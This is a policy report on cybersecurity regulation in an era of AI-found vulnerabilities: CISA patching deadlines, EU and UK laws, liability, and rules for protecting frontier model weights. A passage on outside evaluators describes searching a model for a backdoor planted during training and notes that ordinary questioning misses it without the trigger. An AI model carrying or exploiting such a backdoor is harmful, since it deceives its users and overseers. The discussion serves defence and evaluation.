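Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, base this account on notes by a law firm and an industry group, not on the order itself. They say the government acted ostensibly because of the security risks of making such models widely available.

According to the title of the law firm's note, the department authorised release to "specific trusted partners", so the restriction had exceptions. By 6 October Anthropic was again offering its most capable models to approved security teams, but it is unclear whether the government had withdrawn the order or granted licences under it. Glasswing firms' disclosures stayed high through the summer. If the firms lost access to Mythos Preview at all, either the interruption was too short to show in Mosk's monthly figures or they had enough earlier findings to keep publishing.

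If the gateway company were British, such an order could stop it halfway through a search of its code. It would keep the fixes it had already made, but it could not use the model to check them or look for more flaws. Its American rivals might be able to carry on. A foreign government that had built its national defences around the model would be worse off, because it could lose the model during an attack.

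Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access, share computing with their neighbours and keep open-weight models as a fallback. But in the British and American government tests, the open-weight model Kimi K3 finished a simulated network attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. On a separate test of 41 flaws in web browser software, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code, while the best closed models did so on about 20. Defenders who switched to it would probably miss flaws that attackers with a stronger model could exploit.

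For now, the loss would matter less to most operators than these scores suggest. Woodward and Rogoyski note that basic security failings still account for most successful break-ins. A British hospital that had not installed the March patch would gain more from installing it than from keeping access to Mythos.

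## Rules and public programmes that harden software and its operators

Governments can order operators to install fixes, require software makers to sell safer products, or pay for help that small operators would not buy themselves. The table lists the main American, European and British rules discussed below. None of the American rules would require a private hospital to install the March patch.

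| Measure | Who must act | What triggers the duty | What happens if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 26-04 (US) | Civilian federal agencies | A newly disclosed flaw in one of their systems | No fine |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Makers of software and connected devices | Selling in the EU, or learning that attackers are using a flaw | Fines of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover |
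| Product Liability Directive (EU) | Makers of products, including software | A defect that injures a person or damages property | Compensation |
| Secure by Design pledge (US) | Companies that sign it | Signing | Embarrassment |
| Product security law (UK) | Makers and sellers of consumer devices | Selling in the UK | Fines of up to £10 million or 4 percent of worldwide revenue |
| Network and information systems rules (UK) | Operators of essential services | Running such a service above a certain size | Fines of up to £17 million |

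### Patching deadlines for federal agencies

CISA can give binding orders to civilian federal agencies, and on 10 June 2026 it changed how quickly they must fix flaws. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*, reports that the new directive replaced two older ones and ended the requirement to rank flaws by a standard severity score. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) asks four questions instead:

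- Can the public reach the vulnerable system?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog of exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate every step of exploiting it?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

The answers lead to one of five deadlines, according to CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*. The strictest gives an agency three days to fix the flaw and check whether an intruder has already used it. The others are three days without the check, 14 days, 60 days, and the system's next major upgrade.

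VPN Central's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities* gives two examples. If a flaw is in the KEV catalog and gives an attacker total control, agencies have three days to patch it and must also do the check. Agencies can also have three days to patch a flaw that nobody is known to have exploited, if the system is publicly reachable and an attacker could automate the attack and take total control. This second rule partly makes up for a weakness of the catalog, which lists flaws too late to help their first victims.

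The gateway's flaw would meet the strictest test once attackers had used it and CISA had listed it. A hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs, a civilian agency, would then have three days to fix it, while a private hospital would have no deadline. A CISA official told AFCEA, a defence and technology association, that CISA's authority covers only the civilian executive branch, though it encourages everyone else to follow the directive. The directive does not bind contractors either, but the law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) notes that agencies must review their contracts with firms that support or run their systems.

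IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) calls the deadlines unusually aggressive and says that most mature companies give themselves more time. The deadlines are counted in calendar days, so a three-day deadline that starts on a Friday evening ends on Monday evening. They also apply to cloud services, which an agency is responsible for but only the supplier can fix.

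CISA has little power to punish agencies that miss deadlines. Under the previous directive, agencies had to report their progress, but CISA did not penalise late ones, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. In Mascellino's article, Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs asked who would make sure that agencies assess their risks properly instead of treating the assessment as a formality.

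Agencies have until about 7 December 2026 to comply fully, so it is too early to judge the directive. The security vendor Tenable, citing Verizon's 2026 breach report, says that organisations in general completely fixed a smaller share of KEV flaws in 2025 than in 2024, when they fixed 38 percent. Most of those organisations had no legal deadline. In 2024 the security-ratings firm Bitsight found that federal agencies were more likely than other organisations to meet the catalog's deadlines. This suggests that a binding deadline helps even without fines, although agencies differ from companies in other ways.

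The directive also depends on how quickly CISA works. CISA publishes the answers to three of the four questions for every CVE entry, and agencies answer only the one about public exposure. At the 2026 rate of disclosure, CISA has to assess about 310 flaws a day. If CISA is slow to record that attackers can automate an exploit, a flaw that should have a three-day deadline may get a longer one.

### Hurried patches and the November outages

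Three days leave little time to test a fix. In November 2026, several large outages raised the question of whether organisations were already patching too fast. Vicens and Anand (2026) report in *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* that a disruption at JPMorgan Chase on 16 November also affected other banks. Yuval Itzchakov of the company A Security told them that emergency patches were going into core systems within hours, often without full testing. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that companies' patching was sometimes causing short-term disruption.

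The evidence that patching caused these outages is weak. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, told Congress that nothing so far indicated the outages were related, and the head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, called JPMorgan's outage an isolated incident. Their statements don't contradict Rubio's, because several organisations could each have installed a different bad patch in the same month. But The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reported that the causes were still unclear, and CISA's comparison found only slightly more outages than usual.

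The cause of an outage the previous year is better documented. On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare was adding protection against a newly disclosed flaw in React Server Components, software that many websites use. Its engineers switched off an internal testing tool that could not handle the change. Switching it off triggered a bug in an older part of the network. IBTimes UK's *Banks, Shopify, Zoom Hit Again* (2025) reports that the failure affected about 28 percent of the web traffic Cloudflare carried. The outage lasted only about 25 minutes because the engineers could undo the change.

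A simple model shows when testing is worth the delay. Suppose an untested fix has a 5 percent chance of causing an outage, and every two days of testing halve that chance. Let F be the cost of an outage, A the cost of a break-in, and h the daily chance of a break-in while the flaw remains. If the operator tests for t days, its expected cost is roughly

hAt + 0.05F × (1/2)^(t/2).

The first term is the risk of waiting and the second is the risk of a bad fix. The total is smallest when

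t = 2 log₂(0.0173F/(hA)),

or at zero if that number is negative. The figures in the table are invented.

| Operator and flaw | Cost of an outage | Cost of a break-in | Daily chance of a break-in | Best testing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, attackers using the flaw | $200,000 | $2 million | 0.5% | None |
| Hospital, attackers not using it | $200,000 | $2 million | 0.01% | 8 days |
| Bank, attackers using the flaw | $20 million | $20 million | 0.5% | 3.6 days |
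| Bank, attackers not using it | $20 million | $20 million | 0.01% | 15 days |

These results support the directive's general approach of allowing days for flaws that attackers are using and weeks for most others. They also show that a single deadline can't suit everyone, since this bank would do best to test for slightly longer than three days. The bank could avoid most of the trade-off by quickly restoring the old version when a fix causes an outage. If that cut the cost of an outage to $2 million, the bank should install the fix for the flaw under attack immediately.

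Regulators can unintentionally encourage operators to delay security fixes. The Treasury and the OCC called banks within minutes of JPMorgan's outage, and the OCC plans to examine the incident in depth. A bank that waits a month to install a fix is unlikely to get such a call unless someone breaks in. If supervisors ask only about outages, a cautious manager will test fixes for longer than is safe.

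### What the EU requires of software makers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act gives the gateway company a reason to write better code, which deadlines for operators don't. It covers nearly all software and connected devices sold in the Union, wherever the maker is based. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, describes it as a law about process. The maker must assess the product's risks, list its components, sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and fix new ones without delay during a stated support period, but the product doesn't have to be free of flaws.

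Only part of the Act applies so far. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and give more details within 72 hours. They must also tell affected customers and send the authorities a final report within 14 days of having a fix. Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027.

The reporting duty covers products already on the market, so if attackers were using the gateway's flaw, the company would have to report it even if it had sold the gateway in 2020. But the rules on design and support generally apply only to products sold from December 2027, so a European hospital could spend years using an older gateway that never had to meet them. Medical devices have separate rules, and the Act does not cover the hospital's scanner.

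From 2027 the Act should help buyers tell secure products from insecure ones. The maker must put the CE mark on a product to show that it meets the requirements, and national authorities can fine the maker or order the product off the market. For most products, though, the maker checks its own compliance. Nobody can yet say whether the Act makes products safer, because its main duties do not apply yet.

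### Whether AI makes the Act obsolete

Mayoral-Vilches, who works for the security company Alias Robotics, argues that AI agents have already undermined the Act. The European Commission proposed it in September 2022, about ten weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the final text does not address attackers' use of AI.

He argues in his paper that the Act rests on four unstated assumptions: that finding flaws takes scarce human skill, that a maker can know a product's exploitable flaws on the day it goes on sale, that exploitation is rare enough to notice and count, and that makers can fix flaws before attackers use them. In his view, the Act can survive the failure of the first assumption because it requires makers to set sensible priorities, not to fix every flaw. He thinks it can't survive the failure of the other three.

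He is right that "no known exploitable vulnerabilities" means less than it used to. An AI agent may be able to find a flaw for about $100 a week after the sale, even if nobody knew about it on the day. Finding the flaw does not reopen the assessment, because under the Act only a substantial modification to the product does. But he goes too far in calling the resulting certificate false. The maker must keep fixing flaws throughout the support period, so buyers also know from the mark that someone is responsible for repairs. A camera from a company with a working update system is safer than one from a company without it, even if AI can find flaws in both.

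The reporting rule has a different weakness. It requires reliable evidence that an attacker has exploited the flaw, whereas the KEV catalog also accepts attempts. The early evidence on October's PHP flaws showed many attempts but no confirmed success, so a European maker with only that evidence would not have had to report them. Mayoral-Vilches warns that evidence of exploitation could end up being either everywhere or nowhere, and in the PHP case, which of these is true depends on whether attempts count.

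His most alarming figures cover 3,549 flaws with known exploits. The median time from disclosure to a working exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. By 2025, attackers or researchers had an exploit for 54 percent of these flaws on or before the day of disclosure, and for 58 percent within 24 hours. He concludes that makers can't keep up with the exploits.

The same figures can be read more hopefully. For the 54 percent, the exploit already existed at disclosure, so there was no chance to patch before it appeared. Of the remaining 46 percent, only about one in eleven had an exploit within a day. A fast fix could still arrive in time for many of the others, though a quarterly update might not. The data also exclude the majority of flaws, for which nobody has built an exploit.

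Mayoral-Vilches proposes continuous certification. An AI agent under human supervision would keep attacking the product with current methods and help fix what it found. Regulators would publish a regularly updated standard of what attackers can do, and a large change in those abilities would reopen the product's assessment. In the meantime, the EU could issue guidance on how makers should justify which flaws they fix first.

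To test the defensive part, his paper compares attacks on two robots, a humanoid and a lawn mower, with and without his company's protection. The protection cut the share of goals an attacking agent achieved from 79 to 14 percent against the humanoid and from 75 to 8 percent against the mower. But it combined the defending agent with a firewall and other conventional measures, so the comparison can't show how much the defending agent contributed. His company also sells this kind of product and supplied much of the evidence.

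In another experiment he cites, AI agents attacked and defended the same systems. Defenders patched 54.3 percent of the flaws, while attackers got in 28.3 percent of the time. When the defenders also had to keep the system running and prevent every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That does not show that the two sides are equal, though he calls the result an equilibrium.

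Continuous certification would suit a large company that already tests its products all the time. For a small maker it could be expensive, and a legal standard that changes with attackers' abilities would make it hard to know in advance what the law requires. Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges that the agent could also become a target, since it has privileged access to the product it protects. The EU could start with internet-facing products, such as the gateway, where a new exploit does the most harm.

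### Making software companies pay for harm

Liability law lets victims claim compensation after damage has occurred. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers products sold after that date. Because victims sue private companies under national law, people in a country that misses the deadline may have to rely on the old rules until it adopts the new ones.

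Suppose an intruder uses the gateway's flaw to shut down a hospital's equipment and a patient is injured. The patient would have to show that the gateway was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that the gateway company was careless. Proving this is difficult for an outsider, so a court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. The intruder's part in the harm doesn't reduce what the company owes her.

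The hospital could not claim under the directive, which compensates only people. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, but not a business's lost income or a patient's loss of privacy, so it does not cover much of the harm from ordinary break-ins. It exempts free software that volunteers develop outside any business, which protects maintainers already struggling to handle the vulnerabilities found by AI from liability.

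A company can be liable for failing to supply a security update, but the directive's preamble says it should not be liable when the owner fails to install one. If the intruder broke in four months after the March patch came out, the company could blame the hospital's delay in installing it. The patient would then have to argue that the gateway was already defective when it was sold.

In most countries, a maker can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. AI may weaken this defence, because a maker will struggle to argue that a flaw was undiscoverable if a widely available model can find it in an afternoon.

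The United States has no comparable law for software. President Biden's 2023 cybersecurity strategy proposed making companies liable when they fail to take reasonable precautions and limiting their ability to disclaim responsibility by contract. It also proposed protecting companies that follow recognised secure practices. Congress did not enact these proposals while he was in office.

The case for liability is that a firm spends more on security when it bears more of the loss. In the Gordon and Loeb example with a $5 million expected loss, raising the firm's share from a quarter to a half would increase its spending from $254,000 to $400,000, which closes about two fifths of the gap to what it would spend if it bore the whole loss. The case against liability is that courts would have to decide what counts as reasonable security for thousands of different products, often years later, and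 companies might spend the extra money on lawyers and insurance. Liability would also do little to deter a small maker that would go bankrupt before paying.

A law that protects makers who follow a published standard would be more predictable, but its effect would depend on what the standard required. Requiring memory-safe languages or regular automated testing could prevent whole classes of flaws, whereas requiring a written policy might not prevent any.

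### Purchasing rules and pledges

The US government can also influence software makers because it is a large customer. In 2022 the White House budget office told agencies to use software only if the maker stated that it followed certain secure development practices. A company that lied could face a fraud case, but agencies generally accepted these statements without checking the code.

President Biden tried to strengthen this system just before he left office. To make software suppliers more accountable, his order (Federal Register, 2025) would have required them to send CISA evidence for their statements. President Trump removed those requirements in June 2025. In January 2026 the budget office also withdrew the 2022 rule, saying it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies may still ask for the statements, but they no longer have to.

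The old rule was weak because a form shows only what a company is willing to sign. The January 2025 order would have addressed this by requiring evidence, but it did not last long enough for anyone to find out whether the evidence improved the software. Leaving the choice to each agency may save effort on low-risk products, but a supplier may face different demands from each agency, or none, and smaller buyers such as hospitals lose a signal they could have used when choosing software.

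CISA's voluntary Secure by Design pledge began in May 2024 with 68 companies. Signatories agreed to try to make measurable progress within a year on seven goals, including wider use of multifactor login, fewer default passwords and fewer flaws of at least one common type. Other goals were to make it easier for customers to install fixes and find evidence of intrusions. Microsoft customers hacked in 2023 lacked such evidence if they had not paid for premium logs.

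A pledge like this can spread good habits among companies that already want to improve. But each signatory chooses how to measure its progress, so outsiders can't easily compare companies or tell what would have happened without the pledge. Nobody can enforce it, and it doesn't cover software makers that never sign. The two officials who led the initiative left CISA in April 2025.

### British law

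Britain regulates consumer devices more directly. Since April 2024, makers of internet-connected consumer products have had to avoid default passwords that are shared across devices or easy to guess, provide a contact for people who find flaws, and state how long they will supply security updates. These rules should remove some of the easiest targets for attackers who build networks of hijacked cameras and routers. But makers may choose a short support period if they disclose it, and the law does not cover gateways sold only to businesses. A voluntary code of practice for business software, published in May 2025, contains 14 principles.

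A separate set of regulations from 2018 covers operators of essential services, including energy and water companies and English hospital trusts. These operators must take appropriate and proportionate security measures and report incidents that significantly disrupt their services. An English hospital trust that left its gateway unpatched until July might therefore have to explain itself to a regulator, unlike a private hospital in America. But the regulations set no deadline for patching, and a fine on a public hospital takes money from the same budget that pays its network staff.

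The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to expand these rules. In its original form, the bill extended them to large data centres and firms that manage other organisations' computers, and let regulators apply them to suppliers whose failure could disrupt essential services. It required organisations to give a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. The bill also raised the maximum fine to £17 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher.

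The ConnectWise break-in shows why the bill reaches beyond operators, because customers could do little about their supplier's security. But ConnectWise mainly supplies firms that manage other organisations' computers, so a regulator might have to designate it as a critical supplier before the new duties applied. Regulators would therefore need to identify critical suppliers before an attack.

### CISA's staff and budget

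CISA has lost much of its workforce, with nearly 1,000 fewer employees in November 2026 than when President Trump took office, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* (2026). A year earlier, its acting director told staff in a memo obtained by Cybersecurity Dive that about 40 percent of posts in key areas were vacant. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy under President Obama, said in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) that the agency lacked the "bench strength" to advise policymakers as it normally would.

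The administration has since reversed course. Federal News Network's *CISA chief details hiring progress, AI BOD* (2026) reports that in June the administration planned to fill 329 critical posts, and the Homeland Security secretary said CISA needed about 600 more people. On 25 November the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) announced a coordinated effort to modernise federal systems. According to MeriTalk, it said CISA had added more than 200 people, expected to hire over 400 more, and was now exempt from the usual hiring limits.

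Even if all 400 arrive and nobody else leaves, CISA will be smaller than it was in January 2025. It would have about 600 fewer people if November's figure already includes the 200 recent hires, and about 400 fewer if it doesn't. The new staff may take months to start. IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences* (2026) reports that about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearance in September. Headcount also doesn't measure experience, and almost all of the agency's senior officials had left by mid-2025.

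Most of the other November measures were reorganisations or existing programmes. The White House will move its cyber teams under the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council, but it gave no completion date, according to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*. The announcement also repeated the three-day rule from June and included nearly 500 engineers whom a separate programme had already hired for agencies across the government.

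Staffing is a bigger obstacle than funding. Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for CISA in 2027, around 3 percent more than in 2026, according to MeriTalk. Their plan includes more than $60 million for hiring in critical posts, at least ten regional offices, and a cybersecurity adviser for every state and territory. A single adviser covering a whole state could help the hospital decide what to fix first, but couldn't do much of the fixing. CISA has also had no Senate-confirmed director during Trump's second term, CyberScoop reports, though the president has now chosen Michael LoSapio of the software company Palantir.

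### Help for hospitals, utilities and local government

Deadlines do little for small operators that lack the staff to meet them. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told CISA to widen access to AI defensive tools and other security services for state and local governments and for infrastructure operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and utilities. According to the National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026), the order also asked the budget office to look for grant money, but only for developing AI that detects flaws. A rural hospital with two network staff would probably benefit more from a grant to hire a third.

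The same order set up a clearinghouse, which began work in July as Gold Eagle. It collects reports of flaws from industry and government, ranks them, and coordinates checking and patching. EIN Presswire's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*, a government announcement, says this will reduce duplicate scanning. That would save work for maintainers who receive reports of the same AI-discovered flaw from several people. The announcement gives no figures for flaws fixed, so it does not show that the programme works.

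CISA's CI Fortify programme helps operators plan to keep essential services running during a major disruption. Such planning protects a hospital's patients even when prevention fails. If doctors can reach test results without the hospital's gateway, the hospital can disconnect it during an attack, or restart it for an update, with much less harm.

The FBI has concentrated on advice. In September it urged organisations to patch continuously according to risk rather than in quarterly batches (Starks, 2026, *FBI officials say AI is bolstering adversaries*). On 30 November it announced Countershift, a campaign responding to a surge in attacks that use frameworks such as ARTEX (Jones, 2026, *FBI rolls out Countershift program in response to surge in AI-enabled attacks*). The campaign runs for 90 days through all 55 FBI field offices and is open to any organisation, from a large bank to a county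 government.

Countershift describes six changes in how attackers work and recommends an action for each. Constantin (2026) explains several of them in *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices*. Organisations should know what every password and access key built into their software can reach, and how to shut it off. The ConnectWise attackers used such a credential. Organisations should also check updates before installing them and be able to remove a bad one quickly. This advice is consistent with the lesson of Cloudflare's outage, but following it takes time that a small team may not have.

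The campaign's most useful advice for a small operator may be to decide in advance who can act in an emergency and which protections can take effect automatically. ARTEX attacks can move so fast that a hospital may respond too late if its staff must first find a senior manager in the middle of the night. The hospital could decide this in one meeting, for example by authorising the night supervisor to disconnect the gateway. It would still need someone awake to receive the alert, or a system that can disconnect the gateway automatically.

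## Rules that require AI developers to protect their models

The hospital can prepare for an attack on its gateway, but it can't make an AI developer guard its model weights. A developer that counts only its own losses will spend too little on guarding them. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study, describes four ways to get developers to do more. It draws on American security rules for industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and on 17 interviews with people from government, AI companies and the security industry.

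### Four approaches

| Approach | Who sets the standard | Who checks it | What failure costs | How it keeps up with new threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal regulation | A new institute in the Commerce Department, under an act of Congress | Government inspectors and penetration testers | Fines, or a halt to training or release | Some rules state a result and let developers choose the method, but formal rules change slowly |
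| Authorisation for federal use | The office that already approves cloud services for agencies | An accredited private assessor, then that office | Loss of government business | Developers renew every two years or so, and undergo a new assessment after a major change to a model |
| Industry consortium | A committee of developers and security experts | An accredited private auditor, then another committee | Loss of a certificate, and bad publicity | Members can revise the standard quickly if they agree |
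| Self-regulation with government help | Each developer, with guidance from NIST | Nobody, unless the developer asks | Whatever the breach and the market cost it | Agencies share intelligence and test defences on request |

Federal regulation would cover every developer of a high-risk model, with more duties for those that used more computing in training. A developer that used more than 10²⁶ operations would have to submit a security plan, report serious incidents within 72 hours and let government testers try to break in. If it failed an inspection, it would have time to fix the problem before any fine, for example 30 days for a critical problem.

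In the study's example, the worst failures carry a fine of $10 million plus $5 million a day until the developer fixes them, capped at perhaps 2 percent of its annual revenue. A company with revenue of $20 billion would reach its cap of $400 million after 78 days. A company with revenue of $100 million would owe at most $2 million, however dangerous the exposed model was. The regulator's power to stop training or release would probably worry a small developer more than the fine.

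Training computation is easy to measure, but a fixed threshold soon goes out of date. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, then after two years a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using about a ninth as many. The new model would fall into a lower tier with lighter duties, even though it would be just as useful to a thief. The regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold, and regulators do not always keep such rules current. Officials left the cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants unrevised for more than a decade, and the programme's legal authority expired in 2023.

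Authorisation for federal use would apply only to developers that want the government as a customer. Mitch and colleagues think regulation would set the highest security bar, but in their own examples the strictest requirement comes from authorisation. A developer whose model handled secret intelligence would need the equivalent of SL5, while regulation would aim for SL3 and SL4. The developer could avoid the SL5 requirement, though, by turning down the work. Mitch and colleagues also base their plan on the budget office's 2022 rule about secure software, which has been withdrawn, so the plan would now need a new basis.

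This approach would close a gap in how agencies buy AI. Several developers already supply models to the government through approved cloud services but do not have to apply the full set of security controls to the networks where they build the models. An intruder could therefore tamper with a model before it reached the approved service.

The American electricity industry tried something like the consortium when its council wrote voluntary standards for the grid. Some companies didn't fully follow them, and in 2005 Congress gave the council the power to penalise violations. AI developers would have even less reason to join if they thought their restraint would help foreign rivals. But they know more than any regulator about which measures stop thefts and which only slow their engineers down.

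Self-regulation with government help imposes the least on developers. Agencies could warn them about particular hackers, test their defences and help to vet their staff. NIST would write technical standards, which developers have lacked for years. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2023), Ee, O'Brien and colleagues noted that NIST listed about 1,000 detailed security measures for ordinary computer systems but had no equivalent list for AI. Two years later, Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures from RAND's security levels with existing standards and still found gaps in areas such as limiting outgoing data and monitoring how people use model weights.

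Evidence from other industries suggests that independent checking matters more than who writes the standard. American health regulators at first relied mainly on hospitals and insurers to assess themselves, and found widespread violations when they began auditing a sample. Defence contractors also assessed their own security until auditors found in 2019 that some had not even set up multifactor login. Many now need an outside assessment to win a contract.

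Checking takes staff, however. The health regulator lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while reported breaches rose. An AI regulator's job would be easier in one respect, since it would oversee a handful of frontier developers instead of more than a million health organisations. The study could not establish which kind of regime produces the best security, because few industries publish the necessary data. It also included relatively few current employees of AI companies, who would know best how much each approach would slow them down.

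### What the law requires now

A law can require a developer to publish a security plan or to reach a certain level of security. A developer with weak defences could meet the first requirement by describing them accurately.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, but it doesn't define "adequate". The security chapter of the EU's code of practice asks each signatory to set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it means to stop, and to take measures that meet the goal. The goal must cover outside attackers who don't work for a state, as well as insiders, which is close to RAND's SL3. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must satisfy the Act in some other way.

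The code's security commitment does not apply to a model if anyone can download a more capable one. This exemption is sensible, because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model, but the commitment can lapse within months as open-weight models overtake the protected one.

The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, and it issued requests for information that month. Officials can use such a request to ask about defences that a developer has not described in public, without accusing it of breaking the rules. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for poor security or for a misleading answer.

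California's SB 53 relies mainly on publication. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, their "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights". The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. But the law lets developers choose their own level of security. This could encourage them to promise less, because a developer that promises SL4 and reaches only SL3 may be in violation even though one that promises and delivers SL2 complies.

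SB 53 also requires little of developers after a theft. A developer must report stolen weights to the state as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. A thief may keep a model for months before using it, and by the time someone is hurt, a warning would come too late to help the gateway company. The EU's code is stricter, because its signatories are supposed to report a theft of weights within days.

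New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish a framework. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has also legislated on frontier AI, in SB 315. A developer that operates in several states must track each law, but one good document may satisfy most of them if the laws only require developers to describe what they do.

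### Voluntary terms in Washington

The federal government has so far chosen something close to self-regulation with government help. The executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to develop cybersecurity standards for advanced AI, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It also set up a voluntary framework for government review of new frontier models. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) describes this approach as a continuation of the voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained in 2023, with more emphasis on national security. Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) notes that the order draws developers' attention to model security and insider controls.

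The government kept the framework confidential. In September a group of advocacy organisations asked President Trump to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Some secrecy may be justified because a description of a developer's defences could help someone get past them, but the government could publish the level of protection it expects without the details. Customers and legislators would then know whether a developer had agreed to stop criminals or foreign spies.

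On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Nobody can enforce the accord in court, although Trump called it "morally binding".

The external auditor is the most useful addition, given what happened when hospitals and defence contractors assessed themselves. The board committee could also help if it makes senior people answer for security, as the Cyber Safety Review Board wanted at Microsoft. But if each company sets its own standard, the auditor can confirm only that the company met it, not that the standard was good enough.

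### Outside evaluators need access

Some rules meant to make AI safer also make models harder to protect. The EU's code calls for developers to guard their weights, but also to give independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to a model's internal components where appropriate. Each evaluator with such access is another person a thief could bribe, deceive or impersonate.

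Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, set out to map these risks for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They consulted 39 experts, including evaluators and staff of AI developers. They distinguish three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only ask the model questions and read its answers. At the middle level, they can see some of the model's internals and retrain it in limited ways. At the highest, they can inspect and change everything, including the weights.

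Suppose a developer hires ten outside evaluators to find out whether an intruder planted a backdoor in its model during training. Asking the model questions would probably not reveal the backdoor unless the evaluators happened to use its trigger. They therefore want to examine the model's internals while it runs and then retrain it to see whether the hidden behaviour changes, which requires the highest level of access.

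RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. The table shows the three kinds that matter most here.

| Risk | Asking questions | Reading the internals | Changing the internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Medium | High | Medium |
| Working out how to build a similar model | Low | Medium | Not rated |
| Tampering with the model | Not rated | Not rated | High |
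| Getting past its safeguards | High | Medium | High |
| Use of the model to cause harm | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Stolen logins | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access that continues after the contract | Medium | Not rated | High |

The evaluators need to read and change the internals, so the higher of the last two ratings applies in each row. That makes six of the eight risks high. If they only asked questions, only one risk would be high, but they would probably miss the backdoor.

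The developer can reduce most of these risks without refusing access. Hurel and colleagues recommend that it keep the weights on its own machines and have the evaluators work there, in an environment that doesn't let them export files. They also recommend giving evaluators hardware login keys that stop working on the day the contract ends, and checking the security of the evaluators' employer before they start. They list no specific controls for tampering, although it is one of the main dangers of letting evaluators change a model. The developer could address this by giving evaluators a separate copy to retrain and deleting it afterwards.

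Careless or dishonest evaluators would find it much harder to leak a whole model if they worked on the developer's machines than if they received the weights. In 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers the weights of its LLaMA model. The complete model soon appeared on a public file-sharing network, and Meta had no way to recall it.

Evaluators are less independent when they work on the developer's machines. The developer can record everything they do, which helps it catch a thief but also shows it what they are testing. It could then fix only the faults they were about to find. One solution is to show the records to the developer's security staff but not to the people who trained the model. The problem gets worse at SL5, where the draft standard allows only approved code near the weights. Evaluators would have to submit each test in advance, which is difficult when searching for an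 unknown backdoor because the search involves a lot of trial and error.

The ratings are the participants' judgements, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Few of the incidents they cite involved evaluators. Google supported the project and decides how much access outsiders get to its own models, though the participants also included independent evaluators who want more access. The matrix is most useful as a list of questions to settle before a contract begins. A developer can't use it to estimate how likely a theft is, or to decide whether finding a backdoor would be worth the risk.

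### Whether standards become box-ticking

Critics of security standards say that companies learn to pass inspections instead of stopping attackers. A security expert told Mitch and colleagues that organisations may assume they are secure once they have completed the required steps. Independent tests of the scanning tools used to check compliance with the payment card industry's standard also found that some missed known flaws, and businesses with serious weaknesses sometimes received certificates.

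Detailed rules can also suit one site and not another. A rule that every building with dangerous chemicals must have a fence makes little sense for a laboratory on a university campus, where locks on the building would work better. A rule that only requires sites to keep intruders away from the chemicals avoids this problem, but then an inspector has to judge whether the locks are good enough.

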